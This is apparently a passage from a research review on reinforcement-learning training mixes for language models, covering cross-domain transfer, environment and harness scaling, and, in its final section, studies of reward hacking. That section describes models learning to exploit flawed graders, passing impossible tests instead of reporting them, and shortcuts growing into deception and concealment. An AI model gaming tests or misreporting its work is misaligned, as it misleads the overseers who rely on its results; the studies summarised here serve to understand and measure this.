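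*Transferability for General Reasoning* treats the choice of the next domain as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler who doesn't know which machine pays best has to divide the time between trying all of them and playing the best one so far. Here each domain is a machine. At every step, the curriculum picks a domain, trains on 64 problems from it and calculates a feedback score S. It then updates its running estimate Q of the domain's value:

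new Q = 0.7 × old Q + 0.3 × S

S = 0.2 × L + 0.8 × T

L measures how much the model can currently learn from the domain. It is the average absolute value of the advantages, put on a common scale. With four rollouts per problem, the average is 0 if all pass or all fail, 0.87 if one or three pass, and 1 if two pass.

T estimates how much training on the domain will help the others. The curriculum takes the gradient from the model's last four layers, compresses it to 4,096 numbers and keeps a moving average of its direction for each domain. Every second step, it computes the average cosine similarity between each domain's direction and those of the other domains, then rescales these averages so that the lowest is near 0 and the highest near 1.

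If science has L = 1 and T = 0.2, and tables have L = 0 and T = 0.9 (invented values), science gets a feedback score of 0.36 and tables get 0.72. If Q settled at those scores and the curriculum had visited both domains equally often, it would choose tables about 1.5 times as often as science. A curriculum that used only L would choose science more often. A small bonus for rarely visited domains keeps every domain from disappearing.

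The study compared this curriculum with simpler ones on two small models, using 1,000 problems per domain and three runs of each method. The scores are averages over the six domains, in percent:

| Curriculum | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Random choice of domain | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Learning signal only (L) | 32.1 | 28.5 |
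| Learning signal and transfer (L and T) | 33.9 | 31.3 |

The gain over the best simpler method was 1.8 points on Qwen and 1.6 on Llama, and each step took less than 1% longer. By around step 60 on Qwen, about half of the training under the curriculum that used only L was on science, whereas the full curriculum moved on to tables.

The ranking was less reliable for individual domains. The gradients from mathematics and code pointed slightly away from those of nearly every other domain, so the curriculum used both less often, yet most mathematics and coding scores were higher than with random choice. On two of the three simulation tests, the curriculum was not the best method for either model, even though simulation had gained so much from tables. This agrees with the theoretical point that gradient alignment poorly predicts the outcome of a whole training run.

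### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Mathematics and ordinary conversation differ in both their prompts and their rewards, so comparing the two can't show whether the prompts or the rewards matter. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts, using the PPO algorithm in every run. The prompts were mathematics problems, web questions on many subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a check of the final answer or a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language-model judge prefers the model's response to another model's. All scores are in percent.

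| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
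| Half mathematics and half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as mathematics training did, but the model trained on mathematics with an answer check scored only about half as high on AlpacaEval as the chat-trained model. The same asymmetry appeared in four runs on the larger Qwen3-8B and with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, although that judge gave lower scores throughout.

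Chat training may have provided some information about correctness, as Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to recognise good reasoning. Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker but not small, since training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%. The starting model had never learned to act as an assistant, so practice at writing complete answers of any kind probably helped.

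Training on just 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the mathematical gain, with scores of 76.4% on MATH-500 and 34.8% on AlpacaEval. Using 5,000 prompts added only about three points on MATH-500 but 26 on AlpacaEval. The larger set also meant four times as many updates, so these further gains could come from the extra prompts, the extra training, or both.

In two-stage training, the order affected both math and chat scores. Training on mathematics and then chat gave 83.2% on MATH-500 and 48.8% on AlpacaEval, while the reverse order gave 80.4% and 52.2%. Imitation transferred much worse than reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate 5,000 example conversations lowered its MATH-500 score from 71.6% to 46.2%.

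### When mathematics improves and passage extraction declines

Sometimes one skill improves while another gets worse in the same run. Raj and colleagues describe such a case in a model for English and eight Indian languages. The model has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion for each token. Before reinforcement learning, it trained on example answers, 36% of them in Indian languages.

The first mix contained mathematics, structured data output, a workplace assistant with tools, and multiple-choice questions. After 40 steps, the model's score on MATH, a test of 5,000 problems, had risen from 48.7% to 84.8%. Its F1 score on XQuAD-Indic, a test of extracting short answers from passages in Indian languages, had fallen from 36.5 to 17.2. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct phrase.

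Scores fell mainly on tasks that combined an Indian language with a supplied passage. Neither the language nor the type of task explains the fall on its own. The score on the English version of the same test rose from 67.2 to 78.9, and several other tests in Indian languages improved, including translation and multiple-choice questions.

Much of the failure involved answering in English. The share of XQuAD-Indic answers written in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. When the correct phrase is in Hindi, an English answer gets little or no credit, even if the model has found the right part of the passage. The score therefore doesn't show how much of the fall came from a loss of reading ability and how much from the switch to English.

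Raj and colleagues examined the rewards for an explanation, since some of the graders accepted English answers. In groups that contained answers in both Latin and Indian scripts, the Latin-script answers earned 0.168 more reward on average. The gap shrank to 0.066 when the team included very short answers. The answers also differed in other ways, so this is only an association between script and reward.

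Groups with both scripts then became rare, making up 1.7% of groups in fresh samples at step 20 and none at step 40. The habit would then be hard to reverse, even with a grader that checked for it, because the model would have no contrast between scripts to learn from.

### How much of the mathematics gain came from answer format

The MATH grader looks for a final answer inside a box, a standard piece of mathematical markup. Before reinforcement learning, the model boxed 55.2% of its answers, and 91.1% of the boxed ones were correct. Afterwards it boxed 91.6%, and 92.6% of those were correct. The unboxed answers rarely earned credit, so the overall scores were:

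- before: 0.552 × 91.1% + 0.448 × 1.5% ≈ 51%
- after: 0.916 × 92.6% + 0.084 × 11.4% ≈ 86%

The share of answers the model boxed rose by 36.4 percentage points. At the original accuracy of 91.1% among boxed answers, that increase accounts for about 33 of the 34.8 points gained, or 95%. Better accuracy among boxed answers accounts for only 1.4 points. The headline gain of 36.1 points is slightly larger because it averages the scores from seven parts of the test.

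The calculation doesn't prove that the model could already solve the problems whose answers it had failed to box. The newly boxed problems may have been harder or easier than the rest, and Raj and colleagues did not check whether the unboxed answers were correct. But the model's score on AIME 2025, a much harder test, rose only from 72.9% to 74.4%. A model that could already solve nearly three-quarters of those problems could probably solve far more than half of the easier ones in MATH.

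### What the repaired mix cost

Raj and colleagues then trained a second model from the same starting point, adding instruction-following tasks in Indian languages. These tasks made up 20.8% of the prompts, and mathematics made up 40.5%. The reward for the new tasks included a bonus of up to 0.3 for words in the requested script and an equally large penalty for repetition. In an earlier attempt with only Indian-language data, the model had learned to answer English prompts in Indian scripts as well, so the researchers reserved another 9.9% of the prompts for English.

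| Test | Before reinforcement learning | First mix | Repaired mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| XQuAD-Indic (F1) | 36.5 | 17.2 | 50.4 |
| Instruction following in Hindi | 52.7 | 50.6 | 72.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 51.4 | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 66.7 | 77.3 | 63.3 |

The repair restored extraction and kept the MATH gain, but compared with the first mix, programming fell by 13 points, general knowledge by 14 and AIME by 9. All three scores ended lower than before reinforcement learning. Neither mix contained programming tasks, so the first had improved programming through transfer, and the second lost that improvement.

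Even the language problem was only partly solved. On one set of translated instructions, the share of answers in the right script fell from 95.1% before reinforcement learning to 84.6% after it, despite the bonus for using that script.

The second mix, whose environments alternated between one action and one result, also taught the model to make one tool call at a time. The model's scores fell close to zero on tests that require several calls in a single message. When given another turn, it made the missing call in 95 of 96 cases, so it could still choose the right action. On a simulated telephone-company help desk, it scored 26.9 points higher than the model trained on the first mix, but it scored 10.6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, which tests code repair.

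These results come from one run of each mix, and the repair changed the tasks, the reward and the number of rollouts per group at once. They show that two mixes can produce very different combinations of skills from the same starting model, but they don't show which change caused the recovery or the losses.

A later round of training undid the repair when Raj and colleagues replaced the graders with a learned judge of whole answers. Within 20 steps, the extraction score on XQuAD-Indic fell from 50.4 to 17.7, although in the same run the model got slightly better at following instructions based on an Indian-language text. They then trained the model to match the token probabilities of its own earlier version, with no task reward, and the extraction score recovered to 47.1.

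### Where the studies agree and conflict

The table below compares the direction of transfer across the studies. It leaves out the multilingual model because that model trained on several domains at once. "Little" means the target domain improved little without direct training.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles | Simulation | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | **Conflict:** up in Cheng and colleagues and Yin and colleagues, down on average in Li and colleagues | **Conflict:** up in Li and colleagues, little in Cheng and colleagues | **Partial conflict:** up 5.0 points in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, little in Cheng and colleagues | Up, but far less than from chat (Yin and colleagues) |
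| Code | **Conflict:** up in Cheng and colleagues; in Li and colleagues, up for the instruct model and down for the base model | – | **Conflict:** mostly up in Li and colleagues, little in Cheng and colleagues | Little (Cheng and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Puzzles and games | **Agreement:** up in Cheng and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Reasoning Gym | Up (Cheng and colleagues) | – | Little (Cheng and colleagues) | Not tested |
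| Tables | Up (Cheng and colleagues) | Up (Cheng and colleagues) | Little (Cheng and colleagues) | **Conflict:** up 14.6 points in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, little in Cheng and colleagues | Not tested |
| Chat | Up (Yin and colleagues) | Up (Yin and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | – |

The most consistent result is that models improve at mathematics after training on other domains. Training on mathematics has much less consistent effects on other domains. A developer who judged a mix by its mathematics scores would therefore tend to overestimate how widely the training had transferred.

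### Possible explanations for the conflicts

Cheng and colleagues attribute their results to what the models had already learned. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training in almost any domain may bring out abilities the model already has. The data included fewer logic puzzles and tables, so the model has to learn those skills directly.

Results from repeated sampling give this explanation some support. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru was more likely than the base model to find a correct answer within a few attempts, but the base model caught up by 64 attempts. On Zebra puzzles, training extended the range of problems the model could solve. However, none of these studies varied the pretraining. The less familiar domains also included some of the hardest tests, so difficulty could produce a similar pattern.

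Pretraining can't explain every conflict either. Li and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and it then solved 21.5% of their Zebra puzzles. Cheng and colleagues tested two models that other groups had trained on mathematics from the same base model, and neither scored above 1% on a newly generated set of the puzzles. The difference must come from the training data, the puzzles or how the tests presented and graded them.

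Answer format is a likely cause of a gain when the starting model often formats its answers wrongly. The multilingual model left 45% of its MATH answers unboxed. Yin and colleagues found that only 1.8% of their base model's MATH-500 answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after training, so most of that gain came from better reasoning. Format also can't easily explain why training on tables helped simulation more than training on mathematics did, because both sets of training prompts asked for boxed answers. Researchers could settle many of these cases by reporting how many answers the grader could parse and regrading the rest.

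The transfer pattern changed little with model size, both between 7 and 32 billion parameters in one study and between 4 and 8 billion in another. Size may still affect what training adds to the base model. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter Guru model stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts each got, but the 7-billion-parameter one did not. Whether the transfer pattern holds for frontier models is unknown.

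A more serious problem is that most of this evidence comes from one model family, Qwen. Cheng and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or deliberately wrong, an effect that was much weaker in other families. If random rewards can raise a score, a gain after training on puzzles doesn't show that the model learned anything specific from the puzzles.

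Comparisons between model families give mixed results. Yin and colleagues also applied their recipe to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and report that the asymmetry between checkable and open-ended tasks holds across families. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, however, training on randomly chosen domains raised all 14 of Qwen's test scores but lowered four of Llama's. The researchers used a base Qwen model but an instruct version of Llama, because the base Llama never succeeded in several domains and so produced no learning signal there. The difference could therefore come from the family or from the earlier instruction training. Separating the two would require training base and instruct versions from both families on the same problems, including some easy enough for the base Llama to solve.

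## Experiments that vary the number, variety and realism of environments

A developer can enlarge a mix without adding a new domain by running more attempts at the same tasks, writing more tasks for the same software, or building software that behaves differently. Zhang and colleagues call these trajectory scaling, task scaling and environment scaling. Researchers often use "environment scaling" for all three, so the claim that more environments improve a model can refer to any of them.

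### More attempts, more tasks, more rules

A simulated airline website might have 100 booking tasks. Running 64 attempts per task instead of eight adds trajectories, and asking for refunds and seat changes on the same site adds tasks, but both still give practice with only one site's rules. Adding a second airline's site, where unpaid bookings expire after ten minutes and errors come back in a different form, adds new rules.

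Zhang and colleagues also define how far apart two environments E and E′ are. An agent follows a strategy π for a fixed number of steps in each environment, and a record R lists everything it did, saw and received as feedback. The distance is:

d(E, E′) = the largest gap, over the strategies tried, between P(R | π, E) and P(R | π, E′)

The distance between two sites that handle failed payments differently is positive only if at least one strategy reaches a failed payment. For a weak model that never gets that far, the two sites would be the same. The variety in a mix can therefore depend on how capable the model already is.

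### From one environment to 256

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments directly. They wrote 400 environments by hand, each of which generates unlimited problems of one type and checks the answers. The model answers in text and can't run code. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, an environment can check an antiderivative by differentiating it and comparing the result with the original function.

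The team set aside 50 environments at random for testing and drew 50 problems from each. From the other 350 it built four nested training sets:

| Environments | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | The above, plus division, sorting and a number game |
| 16 | The above, plus 12 more, including shortest paths and logical satisfiability |
| 256 | The above, plus 240 more, including grid puzzles, counting problems and integration |

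The four starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on examples of reasoning, and two models of the same size already trained with reinforcement learning. All four were more accurate on the unseen environments with each larger set. Zeng and colleagues plot these gains as curves but give no figures for the individual steps.

The amount of data can't explain the result, because even one environment can generate unlimited problems and every run used the same training setup. After 400 steps of 128 problems each, a model had trained on 51,200 problems. In the smallest set of environments, all of these were multiplication problems, while in the largest, each environment supplied about 200 on average.

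The random split put closely related problems in both the training and test sets. The test set contains CountdownClose, SubgraphIsomorphism and MinimumSpanningTree, while the largest training set contains CountdownEqual, GraphIsomorphism and MinimumSpanningTreeCounting. A larger training set is more likely to include a close relative of any given test problem, so some of the gain may come from those relatives and not from better general reasoning. Holding out whole families, such as all graph problems, would distinguish between these explanations.

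Tests from outside the collection give some evidence of broader improvement. Zeng and colleagues trained ProRL-1.5B-v2, one of the two models with earlier reinforcement learning, on all 400 environments. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Continuing its original training on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. But the model had already been trained on that set for more than 20,000 GPU-hours and had stopped improving, so almost any new material might have raised its score more.

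A fairer comparison started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning. With identical training setups, the model trained on the 400 environments scored roughly two points higher than the one trained on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. This shows an advantage for a broad set of puzzles over a large set from one domain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of environments.

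None of these tests involve tools or failed actions. Zeng and colleagues suggest that solving such problems by hand gives a model practice in breaking a problem down, checking and backtracking, but they did not measure these skills separately.

### Difficulty that follows the model

Every run with the nested sets also adjusted the difficulty. Each environment starts at level 0, and the next level opens once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the highest open level and got at least 90% right. Training draws evenly from the highest open levels, up to four. Problems with a 90% pass rate can still be useful because, with the 16 rollouts per problem used here, about 81% of groups would contain at least one failure if every problem had that pass rate.

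Zeng and colleagues compared this adaptive method with fixed difficulty ranges in separate runs on sorting and multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the share of problems that produced a learning signal eventually fell to zero. With levels 0 to 100, the share stayed above zero but was much lower than with the adaptive method, and the model learned less. The 0 to 100 range was a weak baseline, because a sorting list at level d has roughly 3 × 1.1^d numbers, which is about 20 at level 20 and about 41,000 at level 100.

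The joint runs on 256 environments give stronger evidence for adapting difficulty. After 400 steps, the highest open level ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all these levels but gave worse results than adaptive difficulty for all four models. Adding environments without adjusting their difficulty would probably help less than the nested sets suggest, because many of the new problems would produce no training signal.

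### The same tasks under different harnesses

Variety can also come from the harness. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the tasks fixed and wrote three versions of each of five harness components:

| Component | Plain version | Two altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Direct rules | The same rules inside a product description or a story |
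| Tools | Ordinary names | Related names or meaningless ones, with useless extra tools |
| Results | Raw output | Output surrounded by technical details in two formats |
| History | Kept in full | Older steps summarised, with five or three recent turns kept |
| Procedure | Free | A plan first, or a plan with a progress check every three steps |

The five components, with three versions each, combine into 3⁵ = 243 harnesses. Bai and colleagues trained on 18 of them, chosen so that every version appears six times and every pair of versions from different components appears twice. Any two components have nine possible pairs of versions, so the number of harnesses in a balanced set must be a multiple of nine. A classical bound for such designs also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses, so 18 is the smallest possible size.

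They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 13,500 tasks that involve working with files. One kind of test used 18 combinations absent from training, and another used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding assistant. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in percent on two benchmarks of such work:

| Training harnesses | ClawGym-Bench, new combinations | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, new combinations | PinchBench, Claude Code |
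|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| 3, covering every version | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18, chosen at random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18, balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

Training on three well-chosen harnesses worked about as well as training on 18 random ones, so the choice of harnesses mattered at least as much as the number. Training on all 243 with the same budget gave worse results than training on the balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used in the test.

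The larger model's results show that training can tie a skill closely to one interface. After training on the plain harness alone, the model scored 59.8% on ClawGym-Bench in that harness and 48.1% in the new combinations. After training on the 18, it scored 59.6% in the plain harness and 58.6% in the new combinations. The added variety removed nearly all of the drop in the new combinations and left the plain-harness score almost unchanged.

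Those unfamiliar settings were not very far from training, because the model had already seen each component version and only the combinations were new. Claude Code is a harder test, and the benefit of training on 18 harnesses there depends on which single harness is used for comparison. Bai and colleagues trained the smaller model on each of four single harnesses. Its Claude Code scores, averaged over three benchmarks, ranged from 28.6% to 36.1%, compared with 37.2% after training on the balanced set of 18. The best single harness had unfamiliar tool names, cluttered results, shortened history and compulsory planning, so one demanding harness may provide much of the benefit of 18.

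To see which skills had changed, the team had GPT-5.4 grade 200 complete rollouts in each test harness. The model improved most at tracking state, complying with workflows and recovering from errors. It also got better at following instructions and handling tools, but improved less at reading results. This is evidence that planning, tool use and error recovery can develop together, and that the model learned more than a format.

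The evidence is better for error recovery than for planning. Twelve of the 18 training harnesses required a plan and the plain harness did not, so the mix trained planning directly. No harness version specifically required error recovery. However, the judge saw the whole rollout, so a successful ending could have raised its scores for the earlier steps.

### Long office tasks

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) presents WorkForge, which builds office tasks around real files from the web. In one task, the model has to compare investment returns across regions using 297 data files. It must notice that some files stack monthly and annual figures in the same table and that −99.99 means a missing value. It then produces a presentation, a spreadsheet and a cleaned dataset.

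The study trained two Qwen3.5 models to imitate rollouts from another language model, GLM 5.3, rather than training them with reinforcement learning. GLM 5.3 attempted 16,665 tasks in 40 domains, taking about 32 steps on average. The results show which examples are useful to imitate, but variety might have a different effect in reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored higher on two tests of long tasks when it trained on more rollouts. Its score on Agents' Last Exam was 11.4 before training, 15.7 after training on 1,000 rollouts and 28.7 after training on all 16,665. On WildClawBench, the scores were 18.6, 21.5 and 29.9. But every run made five passes over its data, so the largest run had about 16 times as much training as the smallest. The larger datasets also added both new tasks and new collections of files, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

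Longer examples helped as well. The team trained three models on 1,000 rollouts each, varying only the length:

| Turns per training rollout | Agents' Last Exam | WildClawBench | Distinct actions per WildClawBench task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 13.3 | 22.8 | 17.0 |
| 21–40 | – | – | 33.0 |
| 41–60 | 17.5 | 27.8 | 38.3 |

Training on 1,000 long rollouts came within about two points of training on the full collection on WildClawBench, but scored far lower on Agents' Last Exam. Longer rollouts contain more text to learn from and may come from harder tasks, so length itself may not explain the WildClawBench result.

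Part of what the models learned was specific to a harness. The team trained one model on 8,000 rollouts recorded in Claude Code and another on 8,000 recorded in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. On Agents' Last Exam, which ran in Claude Code, the model trained on Claude Code rollouts scored 24.2 and the other 16.1. On WildClawBench, which ran in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw-trained model led by 6.2 points. It led by only 2.7 points on a third benchmark that used neither harness. These gaps are large enough that testing a model in its training harness could make a skill look much more general than it is.

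Planning and error recovery also seemed to change. After a failed tool call, the 27-billion-parameter model's reasoning grew from 144 to 614 characters on average. The share of its tool calls that searched the workspace for specific evidence rose from 5.9% to 16.2%. Longer reasoning doesn't prove better recovery, though, since the model may have learned to imitate GLM 5.3, which writes more at that point. On GDPval, a test of professional work, the pass rate rose by 13 points for visual presentation, 8.2 for numerical accuracy and 4.5 for reasoning.

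### Why counting environments misleads

WorkForge describes its collection as 16,700 environments. By this report's definitions, it has 16,665 tasks, which models work on mostly with the same file and command-line tools. The files differ, which matters for searching and cross-checking, but models open and edit them in much the same way throughout. Four of the 40 domains account for 32% of the tasks.

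Zeng and colleagues' 400 environments are closer to 400 kinds of problem. In each one, the model reads a question, writes an answer and receives a score, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition much of the variation is in tasks. The most direct evidence that more environments help therefore comes from varying the kind of problem, and may not apply to software with unfamiliar rules.

Bai and colleagues treat harness variation as separate from environment scaling, but Zhang and colleagues count the available actions and the form of the results as part of an environment. Bai and colleagues' single set of environments under 243 harnesses would count as 243 sets of rules under Zhang and colleagues' definition.

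A generator can inflate the count further. If a developer produces 15,000 environments from 146 software libraries, each library yields about 103 on average, and many of those will probably share the same functions, error messages and conventions. A model that can learn these once per library has closer to 146 sets of rules to learn than 15,000. The figure of 146 is also approximate, because some libraries may behave alike and others contain several quite different systems.

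Comparing finished models doesn't solve the problem. The WorkForge team tested an 8-billion-parameter model from EnvScaler, which scored 0.7 on Agents' Last Exam, and a 14-billion-parameter one from Agent World Model, which scored 1.1. A 32-billion-parameter model from OpenThoughts-Agent, a 2026 project that examined task sources and diversity, scored 2.0. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base scored 11.4 before any WorkForge training. The starting model affects these scores so much that they show almost nothing about the environments.

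### How much realism matters

Realism can mean lifelike files, software or requests. WorkForge compared workspaces built from real web files with workspaces that a language model wrote from the same outlines. The real ones had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types, which gives an agent more to search through. WorkForge didn't train separate models on the two kinds, so the comparison doesn't show that models learn more from real files.

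Requests can be unrealistic even when the simulated software is accurate. In Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar system from the data company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when a request gave explicit identifiers and about 40% when it described the same things in ordinary language. Office workers rarely know a meeting's identifier, so a mix whose prompts always supply one would leave out the step of working out what the user means. Calendar Gym was used to test existing models, so the result doesn't show that training on natural descriptions would fix this weakness.

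Training in simplified settings can still improve performance with real software. Models trained in Agent World Model's generated applications got better at using real MCP servers, and training on Bai and colleagues' artificial harnesses transferred to Claude Code. Training on Zeng and colleagues' puzzles, which resemble no real job, raised scores in mathematics and programming. Realism may matter less for general reasoning than for habits that depend on details of the workplace, such as checking which of two similar files is current. Training two models on WorkForge's matched workspaces would test this directly.

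### Diminishing returns and the reply

Several results suggest diminishing returns from adding to a mix. On ClawGym-Bench with new combinations, increasing the number of harnesses from one to three added 11.4 points, and increasing it from three to 18 added 4.0. In WorkForge, the first 1,000 rollouts added 4.3 points on Agents' Last Exam, and the other 15,665 added 13.0, or about 0.8 per thousand.

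Selecting better rollouts can also partly substitute for training on more of them. WorkForge selected 1,000 rollouts by averaging scores from programmed checks and a language-model judge. The resulting model scored 22.1 on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 15.7 for a model trained on 1,000 unselected rollouts. That gain is about half of the improvement from training on all the remaining data. Selecting by either score alone did not improve the result, with the model scoring 14.9 using the programmed checks and 15.6 using the judge.

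Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that careful work on existing environments may help more than generating new ones, and that a business whose software rarely changes may need only more tasks in that software. They largely accept both objections for fixed settings, but argue that varied rules become necessary when the model has to adapt to rules it has not met. Bai and colleagues' results fit this well, since training on 18 harnesses brought no benefit in the plain harness but a gain of more than ten points in new combinations. A developer who tests only in the training harness could therefore miss the benefit of variety.

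The poor result with 243 harnesses is also weaker evidence of saturation than it looks. Each run had 300 steps of 128 rollouts, or 38,400 in total, which gives about 2,130 per harness with 18 harnesses but only 158 with 243. The experiment shows the harm of spreading a fixed number of rollouts thinly, and a longer run might reverse the order. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, training on 256 environments beat training on 16 under the same setup, even though each environment got about a sixteenth as much practice. On PinchBench with new combinations, going from three harnesses to 18 improved results more than going from one to three.

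The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger for adding near-copies of environments than for adding variety. A developer with a small budget would probably do better with a few carefully checked environments that differ in many ways. With a larger budget, the developer could add more new rules before the model got too little practice with each one.

### What no public experiment has tested at frontier scale

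The largest model trained on Zeng and colleagues' nested sets had 7 billion parameters, and the largest in the harness study had 30 billion. WorkForge went up to 35 billion, but used imitation rather than reinforcement learning. No public experiment has trained a frontier model by reinforcement learning on increasing numbers of distinct agentic environments while holding the tasks, difficulty and compute constant. Small models may gain more from variety because they start with fewer skills. WorkForge's results are weak evidence for this. GDPval scores rose by 28.1 points for the base model, but by only 3.0 for a 27-billion-parameter model that had already been post-trained. Large models might instead gain more, if they are better at recognising the rules that different environments share.

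No public frontier-scale experiment has compared real and synthetic software as training material, or held out whole families of environments to test how far the gains generalize. The studies described here measured task success and working habits, not dispositions such as honesty about unfinished work, so they would not have detected a model that adapted well to new software but misreported what it had done there.

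## Experiments on flawed rewards and the conduct they teach

A model rewarded for interfering with the tests in the login task might learn a trick that works only with that test software, or a habit of targeting the grader in any task that has one. It might also become more likely to break rules even when nobody is grading it. The rewards alone don't determine which of these outcomes occurs, so researchers train models on flawed rewards and then test them in other settings.

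Much of this work starts from *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues. Its 1,073 tasks are harmless, and their prompts include an easily exploited grading method. In one task, the model writes a thank-you note that is scored by counting phrases such as "grateful". Taylor and colleagues trained models to imitate exploitative answers. According to Thaman's summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the models then exploited graders in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. Also in 2025, a laboratory reported that hacking learned in its production coding environments had spread to wider misconduct. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally that learned shortcuts can develop into deception and concealment.

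### How a rare exploit becomes common

*School of Reward Hacks* trained models to copy exploits from examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model has to come across an exploit in its own attempts. A flawed grader does the most damage on tasks that the model can't pass honestly. If the only pass in a group comes from cheating, GRPO reinforces the exploit and makes the honest failures less likely, including any attempts in which the model stopped to report a faulty test.

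An exploit can spread even if it is rare at first. If a model cheats in 3% of its attempts and every honest attempt fails, about 22% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one exploit. At a rate of 0.5%, about 4% of groups do, which is still one or two groups in a batch of 40 tasks. Training on each of these groups makes the exploit more common in later batches. Earlier training that makes cheating rare can therefore delay the spread, but prevents it only if almost no exploits occur during the whole run.

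### A character-trained model in hackable coding environments

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether a model trained to follow rules against cheating would still learn to cheat. The researchers first gave gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, character training, which teaches a model a stated set of values or rules. The five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six named cheeses and prefer America. The original model had neither preference, which made it easy to measure how much of the character training survived later.

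The researchers wrote several versions of this constitution and put two of the resulting models through the hackable environments. In the "assigned-rules" version, the rules bind the model because they are in the constitution. The "value-grounded" version derives the other rules from loyalty to America, for example with the argument that cheating on evaluations would reduce the trust that American AI relies on to compete.

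Character training had three stages. The model first trained on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents that describe it following the rules. It then imitated about 5,100 answers to questions about the rules, mathematics and programming. Finally, it went through 60 steps of GRPO in which a Claude model rewarded answers that followed the constitution. The resulting models hacked less than the original on the *School of Reward Hacks* prompts. But they hacked about as often as the original when repairing code repositories, so the rule against gaming evaluations already had less effect in agentic coding than in conversation.

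The hackable environments included small programming tasks, bugs in real repositories and competition problems, all with weaknesses in their checks. Training ran for 50 steps of 40 tasks with eight attempts each, or 16,000 attempts in total. To measure the effect, Khursheed and colleagues used ImpossibleBench, which changes the tests in existing programming problems so that the tests contradict the task. No correct program can pass, so every pass counts as a hack. The instructions tell the model to stop and point out any test that looks wrong.

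On the ImpossibleBench problems taken from LiveCodeBench, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. Character training did not prevent this, as the assigned-rules model reached 52% and the value-grounded model 13%. Both character-trained models also learned to hack on a version of the test without tools, so the habit did not depend on the tools used in training.

Reward hacking spread less outside programming. On *School of Reward Hacks*, which consists mostly of writing tasks, the original model's hack rate rose only slightly, and the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original. The effect of training therefore extended beyond a single trick in a single environment, but most of the measured change was in coding.

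The gap between 52% and 13% is weak evidence that one constitution protects better than the other, because Khursheed and colleagues report that the two models differ no more than repeated runs of the same training do. The 52% figure also averages only two runs, because the team excluded a third in which the model had largely stopped producing its usual reasoning.

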